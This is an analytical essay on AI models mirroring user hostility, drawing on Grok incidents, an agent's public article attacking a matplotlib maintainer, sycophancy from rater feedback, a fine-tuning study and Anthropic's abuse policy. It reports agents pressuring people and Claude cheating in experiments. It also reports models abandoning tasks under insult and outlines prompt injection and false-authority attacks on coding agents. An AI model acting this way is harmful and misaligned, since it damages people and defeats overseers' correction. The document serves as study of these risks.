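The person talking to the model is the most obvious candidate. An angry user might become angrier if the assistant returned some of that anger. Suppose that the model's replies carry $m$ times the hostility of the user's messages, and that the user's next message carries $u$ times the hostility of the reply. After $n$ exchanges, an initial hostility of $h_0$ becomes:

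$$h_n = h_0\,(um)^n$$

If a user escalates, with $u = 1.2$, and the model returns 90% of the hostility it receives ($m = 0.9$), each exchange multiplies the hostility by 1.08, so it doubles in about nine exchanges. If the model returns only 30%, less than 5% of the original hostility is left after three exchanges. In this simple picture, a calm assistant can end a quarrel even with a user who keeps escalating. The numbers are invented, and a real user's anger also depends on whether the assistant fixes the problem.

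A reply to a sad or insecure user can do harm without being rude. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o mini gave less positive feedback after prompts that expressed insecurity. A student who doubts their essay might therefore get more criticism than a confident student with the same essay. One subdued answer to bad news can be kind, but 20 in a row might worsen a low mood.

Companies have treated long conversations as part of the problem. Responding to the parking-dispute study, OpenAI told Desmarais it had set reminders for users to take breaks. But neither that response nor Microsoft's post about Bing includes figures on how users felt afterwards. To measure amplification, researchers would need to ask people about their mood before and after talking to either a mirroring assistant or a calm one.

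A public bot can also harm people who never wrote to it. Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office said that Grok's posts in July 2025 included detailed instructions for raping users of X. Jewish Insider reported that Grok also suggested how to break into one user's home. Such instructions are more dangerous than rudeness because a reader could act on them. OECD's *Grok AI's Abusive Response on Social Media* (2025) lists even the Hindi insults from March as an incident involving harm to mental health, reputation and human rights.

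Agents can do this harm to a particular person, as Shambaugh found. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its article. Shambaugh thinks this happened because the article was well written and emotional, and because checking every claim takes work. His count was informal, and commenters don't represent all readers. Still, a future employer who finds only the article might believe it too.

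Another AI system then added to the damage, which did not require anyone to be hostile. The technology site Ars Technica covered the story with quotes attributed to Shambaugh, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them.

Groups of agents could in theory provoke one another. If two copies of the same model talk to each other, $u$ and $m$ are equal, so there is no calmer party to slow a quarrel. Any value above 1 makes the hostility grow, and agents can exchange hundreds of messages before a person checks the conversation. A model that returned only half the hostility it received would quickly end such quarrels.

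MJ Rathbun spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, according to the agent's operator. Fights there that appear to be between agents could be between people. 404 Media reported that the site contained a huge amount of human activity posing as AI, and Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University of 54%.

A controlled test would be more useful. Li and colleagues replayed days of the party game Werewolf with some remarks reworded. The same method could show whether one insult makes other agents' later remarks more hostile, and whether the hostility reaches agents the insult wasn't aimed at.

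### Can people exploit it?

People have repeatedly got Grok to post offensive text, but usually without exploiting its tendency to match tone. In March 2026, X users asked it for "vulgar" comments, and it produced posts about the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, which killed 97 Liverpool supporters. Vibe 107.6 reported that X's head of global government affairs, Wifredo Fernández, told British MPs there had been "some unacceptable responses" and that engineers were investigating. Manchester United complained about similar posts on the 1958 Munich air disaster, which killed 23 people. At that point, according to LBC, nobody had announced any change to Grok's protections against such requests.

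A calmer manner would not have prevented these posts, because Grok was doing what users had asked. In August 2026, users exploited a loophole involving their profile descriptions to make Grok post false accusations against Musk (IBTimes UK, 2026). That was prompt injection, in which a model treats planted text as an instruction, and it doesn't require emotion either.

The three methods need different fixes. Training a bot to stay calm would help with the user who insulted Grok in Hindi, but it wouldn't prevent the other two. Requests for vulgar jokes about a disaster call for limits on content, while planted instructions call for a better separation between a developer's instructions and everything else the model reads.

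It's also unclear who should answer for posts like these. The Wire reported that, after the Hindi insults, Indian officials were trying to decide whether responsibility lay with the user who wrote the prompt, the developer xAI or the platform X. Stanford law professor Nate Persily told the Washington Post that a broad US ban on hateful but legal AI speech would conflict with the constitution (*X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is.'*, 2025). Libel claims over a chatbot's statements might fare better in court.

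Someone could also use abuse to make an assistant stop working. Guey and colleagues found that several models ended the conversation for good after sustained insults. In a private chat, this would mostly deprive the abusive user of help. But when other people depend on the same assistant, as in a group chat, a shared customer complaint or a software project whose agent reads public comments, a troll might try to insult it until it abandons someone else's task. Guey and colleagues tested only one user per conversation, so their results don't show whether a model would withdraw from everyone because one person was abusive.

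Outsiders may have used a related tactic around the matplotlib dispute, stopping an assistant without insulting it. Shambaugh noticed that chatbots often broke off when he asked them to research the case, which he attributed to their safety filters. Two readers suggested in the comments that people had filled the agent's pages with a piece of text that makes Claude refuse to continue. Enough bad publicity can also lead a company to disable a public bot for everyone, as xAI did with Grok in July 2025.

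Pressure that leads a model to do careless work is harder to spot because the result can look like ordinary help. Deaconu and colleagues linked urgent prompts to less secure code, and in Usman's experiment, a small model took more shortcuts when a message gave it permission. An attacker could combine the two by telling a company's coding agent that a system is down and that the usual checks can wait. Much of the danger would come from the agent accepting a false claim of authority, so checking whether the sender is allowed to waive a rule would probably help more than making the agent less sensitive to emotion.

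In the matplotlib case, the agent was the one applying pressure. Shambaugh described its article as an attempt to "bully its way into your software" by attacking his reputation. Many other programs depend on libraries like matplotlib, so a maintainer who gives in to such a campaign could let bad code into all of them. Shambaugh didn't give in, and the maintainers later decided that the proposed speed-up was too fragile to be worth adding.

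### How serious is the risk?

There are good reasons to doubt that tone matching is a major danger. ChatGPT wrote its threats in the parking disputes as lines for characters, and OpenAI has since retired that model. Claude gave its harshest replies in Anthropic's experiments after researchers had altered its internal activity. Bing Chat is almost four years old, and Microsoft said at the time that its problem took a lot of prompting to produce. None of these cases shows how often a current assistant would become hostile to an angry customer.

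The objection is weaker against the Grok cases, which involved a real product and needed no role-play. Retiring a model also doesn't fix a bad system prompt. Any developer could tell its newest model to reflect the tone of a post, perhaps to make the model sound friendlier. That instruction would apply to every reply, whereas a user who goads a bot into saying something terrible may get only one such reply. Persily made a similar distinction, calling it "less interesting" to trick a bot than to find that its standing instructions were flawed.

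A more basic objection is that rude words usually matter less than wrong actions. A coding agent that swears at its user but fixes the bug does less harm than a polite one that deletes the user's files. Tone can also be a misleading warning sign, since Claude sometimes cheated in Anthropic's experiments while its written reasoning stayed calm.

But publishing text is itself an action. MJ Rathbun's article became a problem because the agent could post it on a public blog, with Shambaugh's name in the title, without anyone reading it first. One reader who commented on the case proposed holding anything an agent writes for the public until a person approves it. That safeguard would work whether the hostility came from mirroring, a personality file or an operator with a grudge.

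When the agent reported that its post was getting negative feedback, the operator corrected its manner, replying, "you should act more professional". A more professional post might have been worse for Shambaugh, because readers would have had less reason to doubt it.

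## How do training and developers' rules change the response to hostility?

Post-training can make a model much less likely to return an insult, because people tend to prefer considerate replies and the model learns from their choices. Those choices can also teach it to apologise too much, or to agree with an angry user who is wrong. Developers try to limit both problems with written rules about tone. Anthropic also lets some of its models leave abusive conversations and bans sustained cruelty towards them.

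### How ratings teach a model to stay calm

Isley and colleagues measured how much people value considerate wording. They showed 200 people replies telling someone who had described a personal conflict that he or she was in the wrong. Beside each reply was a version rewritten to engage more openly with that person's side. Participants rated the rewritten version 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale when the original came from a human commenter, but only 0.13 points higher when it came from a language model, probably because the model's reply was already considerate.

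A developer can train a model on preferences like these. In an idealised version of the training, the odds of one kind of reply against another change as follows:

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{k}$$

Here $p$ is the share of raters who choose the first kind of reply over the other, and $k$ increases the harder the developer pushes the model to follow the ratings.

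Suppose an untuned model answers 40% of insults with an insult and the rest calmly. If 10% of raters choose the insulting reply and $k$ is 2, the odds of an insult fall by a factor of 81, and after tuning the model returns about 0.8% of insults.

The same formula applies to rater preferences that the developer doesn't want. Suppose a model gives in 20% of the time when an angry user insists on a wrong figure. If 55% of raters prefer the reply that gives in, perhaps because it sounds kinder, the model's rate of giving in rises to 27%, or to 65% with $k$ at 10. A preference so slight that a developer might not notice it can therefore make giving in the model's usual behaviour.

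Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. According to *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, OpenAI's rules already discouraged this behaviour. OpenAI linked the fault to changes in how it used user feedback. The case wasn't specifically about angry users, but they may be an especially poor source of feedback, since someone who is furious and wrong is unlikely to reward a polite correction.

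Ratings can encourage appeasement in a similar way. A rater comparing two answers to a programming question can see at once which one apologises more nicely, but has to run the code to find out which one works. A rater who doesn't run it may choose the answer with the nicer apology. Developers could reduce this problem by testing the code first and showing raters the results. In the 2023 conversations, users were more often hostile after an apology, and if empty apologies were part of the cause, testing the code might also reduce that hostility.

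Directly changing a model's internal activity has a similar drawback. Strengthening calm in Claude Sonnet 4.5 also made it more likely to agree with users when it shouldn't.

### Does training for warmth make a model less reliable?

Ibrahim and colleagues tested warmth by training models on replies in which only the manner had been changed. They had a model rewrite an assistant's replies as if they came from the user's closest and most supportive friend, with instructions to show empathy, validate the user's feelings and leave every fact unchanged.

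According to the summary in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026), warm replies increased sycophancy by 11 percentage points and lowered factual accuracy, and the warmth of the training data was the cause.

The rewriting was supposed to preserve the facts, so it shouldn't have taught the models new errors. Cheung and Yang suggest that the problem arises because warm replies in ordinary conversations nearly always go along with the user. A model trained on thousands of these replies may learn warmth and agreement as a single habit. It might then tell an angry customer that a correct invoice is wrong.

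### Training on blunt users and warm replies

If that explanation is correct, a developer could stop the behavior by training the model on warm replies to people who are hard to please, an approach that Cheung and Yang tried.

To choose what kind of user to include, researchers took dialogues labelled with the "Big Five" personality traits, a standard set in psychology, and divided them into ten groups, one for high and one for low levels of each trait. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on each group. The model complied least often with harmful requests after training on users low in agreeableness, who are sceptical, direct and resistant to social pressure.

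The 3,069 training examples for the main experiment started as ordinary conversations with a chatbot. GPT-4o first rewrote each user's message to be blunter and more critical without changing the request. "Could you check this formula?" might become "Check this formula, and don't just tell me it's fine." GPT-4o then rewrote the assistant's reply to be warm and calm, with instructions to "acknowledge tension without mirroring hostility", refuse harmful requests and avoid sycophantic agreement.

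Cheung and Yang compared the resulting models with the originals and with two other versions. One was trained on warm replies to unchanged user messages, following Ibrahim and colleagues. The other was trained on blunt user messages with unchanged replies. They tested all the models on 300 direct harmful requests and a separate set of 265 prompts, most of which used tricks such as persuasion. The table shows the percentage of prompts that did not get a recognisable refusal, so lower is better.

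| Test | Training | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | None | 38.0 | 95.7 | 40.3 | 60.7 |
| | Warm replies | 51.7 | 56.3 | 49.0 | 36.0 |
| | Blunt users | 18.0 | 22.3 | 35.7 | 32.3 |
| | Blunt users and warm replies | 42.3 | 27.7 | 41.3 | 26.7 |
| Mostly tricks | None | 67.2 | 87.9 | 78.5 | 78.1 |
| | Warm replies | 76.6 | 82.3 | 32.1 | 78.1 |
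| | Blunt users | 63.8 | 71.3 | 30.6 | 77.0 |
| | Blunt users and warm replies | 62.3 | 71.7 | 37.7 | 72.5 |

The combined training did better than warm replies alone in seven of the eight comparisons. According to the paper's text, all four models improved on both tests, but Qwen did worse on the second test, at 37.7% against 32.1%. Three of the seven improvements were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

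The results are more mixed when compared with no training. SmolLM and Qwen complied with slightly more direct requests after the combined training. Training on warm replies alone also made these two models more compliant with direct requests, but it greatly reduced compliance in Llama and Mistral, so it wasn't always harmful.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from training on blunt users. On direct requests, three of the four models did best when they trained on blunt users with unchanged replies, and adding the warm replies reduced the gain.

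The warm replies were meant to keep the model friendly. To measure warmth, Cheung and Yang used GPT-2, a small and much older language model, to calculate how much more likely each reply was to follow "My friend said" than "The stranger said". By this measure, the combined training made all four models warmer than the originals. Training with blunt users alone made Qwen and Mistral colder and Llama only slightly warmer. It made SmolLM just as warm as the combined training did, so adding the warm replies brought no measurable gain in warmth for that model and raised its compliance with direct requests by 24 points.

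Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 1.5 to 3.9 percentage points after the combined training. Cheung and Yang give no matching figures for training on warm replies alone, so it isn't clear whether their method lowers scores more or less than the one it is meant to replace.

In another comparison, Cheung and Yang trained models on existing sets of dialogues without rewriting them. Training on dialogues with disagreeable users lowered compliance with direct requests in all four models, by 2 to 43 points, while training on a well-known set of empathetic conversations raised it in three of the four, by as much as 35 points. However, these sets differ in many ways besides the users' manner. The 43-point drop was also in Llama, the model they had used, with the same test, to choose the trait.

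The other comparison used conversations about mental health, and the combined training did better than training on warm replies alone in all eight tests. Llama's compliance with direct requests fell from 61% to 34%, and SmolLM's from 25% to 8%. However, the original Qwen model scored 51% in this experiment and about 40% in the other two, even though the test was the same and the settings removed random variation. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which is larger than several of the effects it reports.

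### Did the models become safer or just more apologetic?

The scoring method may have exaggerated the benefits. For direct requests, a reply counted as a refusal if it contained any of about 30 phrases, including "I'm sorry". A model that learns to apologise more would therefore score as safer even if its answers were otherwise the same.

In one of the paper's examples, two versions of the model were asked how to torture someone. The version trained only on warm replies answered the question. The version with the combined training said it was really sorry but wasn't sure what the phrase meant, and offered to help if the user explained further. This was a clear improvement, but the model apologized and evaded the question when it could easily have refused firmly.

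In another example, a user asked five questions about SQLmap, a tool for finding weaknesses in websites. The third asked how it could get past security filters, and the last asked for an example script to help an attack evade them. After the combined training, the model opened all five answers by calling SQLmap a "trusty sidekick". It never gave the script, but it barely answered the harmless questions either. A small trial of such longer conversations used a trained classifier instead of key phrases. The harmful request succeeded in one of 50 conversations with the combined training and three of 50 with warm replies alone.

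Cheung and Yang also looked for signs that warmth and compliance had become separate inside the models. They calculated a direction in the models' internal activity for each, then measured how similar the two directions were on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity was at most 0.051 after either kind of training, and it never differed by more than 0.014 between the two kinds. This gives little support to the idea that training with blunt users separates warmth from compliance better than training on warm replies alone. Cheung and Yang call the analysis exploratory.

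The main gap in the evidence on tone mirroring is that nobody insulted the trained models. The rewritten users were sceptical and curt, which is much milder than sustained abuse, and the tests measured refusals rather than tone. Sending the same models a few hundred insults and scoring the tone of their replies would take little work, and it would show whether learning from calm answers to difficult people makes a model calmer.

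### Do human-likeness and restraint conflict?

Tantucci and Culpeper argued that a model can't both talk as people do and reliably avoid aggression. If that conflict were unavoidable, we would expect warmer models to be worse at avoiding aggression, although warmth is only one part of being human-like.

In Cheung and Yang's figures, how warmth affects restraint seems to depend on the model and on what else the training examples contain, rather than following a fixed trade-off. SmolLM became equally warm with two kinds of training but complied with 18% of direct requests after one and 42% after the other. Qwen became warmer after the combined training than after training on warm replies alone, and it refused more direct requests but did worse on the tricks. Llama and Mistral fit the trade-off only if the untrained originals are left out. Among the trained versions of each model, the warmest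 complied most often, but the original was cooler than that version and complied with far more direct requests.

Participants in Isley and colleagues' experiment preferred more considerate replies that still told someone they were wrong. Isley and colleagues give the example of a user who likes a bad poem. A model could reply that it understands why the user likes the poem but thinks it has important flaws. Raters who see replies like this can reward kindness and honesty together. They have to choose between the two if they see only a warm reply that agrees and a cold one that doesn't.

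Asking a model to be considerate may make it defer more to the user. Isley and colleagues avoided this by having models form their own judgement first, then word it considerately. A developer could adapt this for angry users by separating the complaint from the abuse. If a user disputes an invoice, for example, the model would first check the invoice using a version of the message with the insults removed, then write its reply to the angry user.

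Isley and colleagues found that common scores for social sycophancy, which count signs such as validation and positive wording, correlate with considerate language (0.64), even in replies that say the user is wrong. Developers who train a model to lower those scores could make it colder without making it more honest.

This evidence weakens Tantucci and Culpeper's claim that the conflict is unavoidable, because people value replies that are both humane and firm. But none of it tests the exact situation they had in mind, in which a conversation turns hostile and keeps getting worse.

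### What do developers ask for?

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in the Model Spec, which it first published in May 2024 and has updated several times. In a summary of an earlier version, OpenAI describes the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and says it can be adapted.

The rules also have different levels of authority, so users can override some but not others. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to roast them. By default, ChatGPT shouldn't abuse the user, but the request generally overrides that default. This partly answers Tantucci and Culpeper, because a user who insults ChatGPT hasn't asked for insults in return.

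Casual swearing is harder to classify because users seldom say whether they want it returned. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, journalist Graham Barlow describes ChatGPT using much stronger language after he used "God damn". He calls this a big change in its personality, and colleagues told him they had noticed it too. He hadn't asked ChatGPT to swear, but its swearing wasn't abuse either, because it was aimed at a fictional character.

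A useful rule would depend more on the target of the language than on the words. Swearing about a character or a broken program can be friendly, but contempt for the user is unfriendly even without swearing. xAI's instruction for Grok to reflect the tone of a post did not make this distinction.

### Ending conversations and banning cruelty

In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end persistently harmful or abusive conversations. The company said that such conversations made Claude show "apparent distress", as Emma Roth reported in *Claude AI will end 'persistently harmful or abusive user interactions'*.

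Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) later added a rule that users may not "engage in sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The rule comes at the end of a list that also bans bullying people, promoting self-harm and glorifying animal cruelty. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the change on October 8, effective November 12.

Anthropic's ban applies only to abuse of Claude that is both sustained and needless. The company told users that it covers only extreme cases of repeated cruelty "with no discernible purpose", according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). It does not cover ordinary frustration, pushback, dark themes in creative writing or tests of the model. Someone who calls Claude a useless idiot after a third failed fix has not broken the rule, because the insult is neither sustained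 nor needless.

The new ban mainly adds a rule against insults, threats and cruelty for its own sake, because Anthropic has separate rules against unauthorised jailbreaking and erotic chats. Jailbreaks and sexual pressure made up most of the mistreatment that Zeng and colleagues found in the 2023 conversations.

Sood (2026) reports in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that Anthropic enforces its policy mainly by ending the conversation, and that the policy doesn't explicitly mention banning users for bullying Claude. But the general terms at the top of the policy let Anthropic warn users or limit, suspend or terminate their access for any violation, so an account ban is possible, though Anthropic hasn't presented it as the normal response.

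The policy also applies to people who use Claude through another company's product. A customer who abuses a shop's support assistant could break Anthropic's rules without knowing that the assistant runs on Claude.

### Is there a good reason for the ban?

Anthropic's main argument is precaution. CubicleZombie (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude*, a reader's summary on the technology site Slashdot, reports that the company acknowledges having no evidence that Claude can suffer, but thinks that uncertainty about AI consciousness justifies some care. The argument has a simple form. If $p$ is the probability that cruelty harms the model, $h$ is how bad that harm would be and $c$ is what the rule costs users, the rule is worth having when:

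$$p\times h > c$$

A person can think $p$ is very small and still support the rule if $c$ is even smaller. Someone who is stopped from needlessly tormenting a chatbot loses very little.

Critics deny that there is anyone to protect. The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends* mocks the company for being outraged by "a chatbot typing 'Ow.'" The serious objection behind the joke is that a model can write "ow" because people write it, just as ChatGPT wrote an angry driver's threats without having a car. If displays of distress are only imitation, they are no reason to raise $p$. A ban could also do harm by persuading lonely or confused users that the model has feelings.

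This objection is strong against treating the model's words as evidence of suffering, but weaker against precaution, because doubting the evidence doesn't establish that $p$ is zero. To reject precaution, the critics would need a positive reason to be confident that the models can't be harmed, or evidence that the rule burdens users more than it appears to.

One drawback of letting a model end abusive conversations could be that it ends others by mistake. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 involves extreme cruelty, and that the model ends 90% of those but also wrongly ends one in 1,000 of the rest. In a million conversations, it would end 90 correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so more than nine in ten of the conversations it ended would have involved no extreme cruelty. To be right in even half of the cases where it ended a conversation, it would have to wrongly end fewer than one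 in 11,000 ordinary conversations.

These figures are invented, but extreme cruelty is rare and easy to confuse with other things, as the many false alarms in Zeng and colleagues' data showed. A model that reads the whole conversation should detect it much more accurately than a list of words. Claude models also seem slow to end conversations, since neither of the two that Guey and colleagues tested announced a permanent end in any final reply.

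Chris Donnelly, the chief executive of Searchable, supports the ban for a reason that doesn't depend on whether Claude can suffer. He thinks it could curb demeaning behaviour that might spill over into how people treat one another, 葉 reports. This is possible, but Searchable studied only messages to chatbots, so its data can't show whether it happens. Some people might instead be more patient with a colleague after swearing at a chatbot.

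### What should an assistant do when a user insults it?

The case for continuing to work after an insult is that insults often contain a legitimate complaint, as in "Still broken, you idiot." Searchable found that abuse often follows a mistake by the assistant, and withdrawing at that point would leave the user to deal with the error. The argument is stronger for agents, because stopping halfway through a task such as moving a company's customer records could cause far more damage than an insult.

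People who prefer that the assistant set a boundary can cite how nurses and other professionals deal with aggression. Cheung and Yang based the de-escalating style of their training replies on guidance from psychiatry and mental health nursing. They chose this style because it preserves rapport without returning hostility or endorsing a harmful premise. A boundary shows that the assistant has noticed the insult and is still willing to help.

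Commenting on the user's behaviour can turn into a lecture and annoy the user further. Limiting the comment to a short sentence before the corrected code would avoid most of that risk. Models can comment and still help, since at least 32 of Grok 4.5's 48 final replies in Guey and colleagues' tests must have addressed the user's behaviour and done some work.

Judging by Zeng and colleagues' sample, most swearing in chats probably isn't an attack on the assistant, so it makes sense for the assistant to match a casual tone without matching contempt. Someone who writes "this bloody spreadsheet" may find a stiff, formal answer colder than "bloody spreadsheets, try this". But the assistant has to judge whether the user is joking with it or furious at it, because a joke is a bad response to a furious user. When the signs are unclear, plain language is safer because it is unlikely to offend anyone.

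Ending a conversation is easiest to defend when the user has no request and sends only abuse. Another polite reply would help nobody, and even someone certain that models can't suffer may see no reason for a company to keep providing them. The best counterargument is that cruelty "with no discernible purpose" can come from someone who is drunk, desperate or thinking about suicide, and for them the end of the conversation could be the worst possible reply. A model should therefore look for signs of a crisis before it leaves, and offer help if it finds any.

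The main disagreement is over how to respond to abusive users who still have a task. In Guey and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5 usually stepped back from the work, while Grok 4.5 usually continued. Stepping back makes sense if abuse might harm the model, or if the developer wants to discourage abuse for other people's sake, but there is little reason to stop if an assistant exists only to serve its user. The best response may also depend on the setting, because someone who insults a chatbot at home can come back later, while a customer with a broken boiler may have nobody else to ask.
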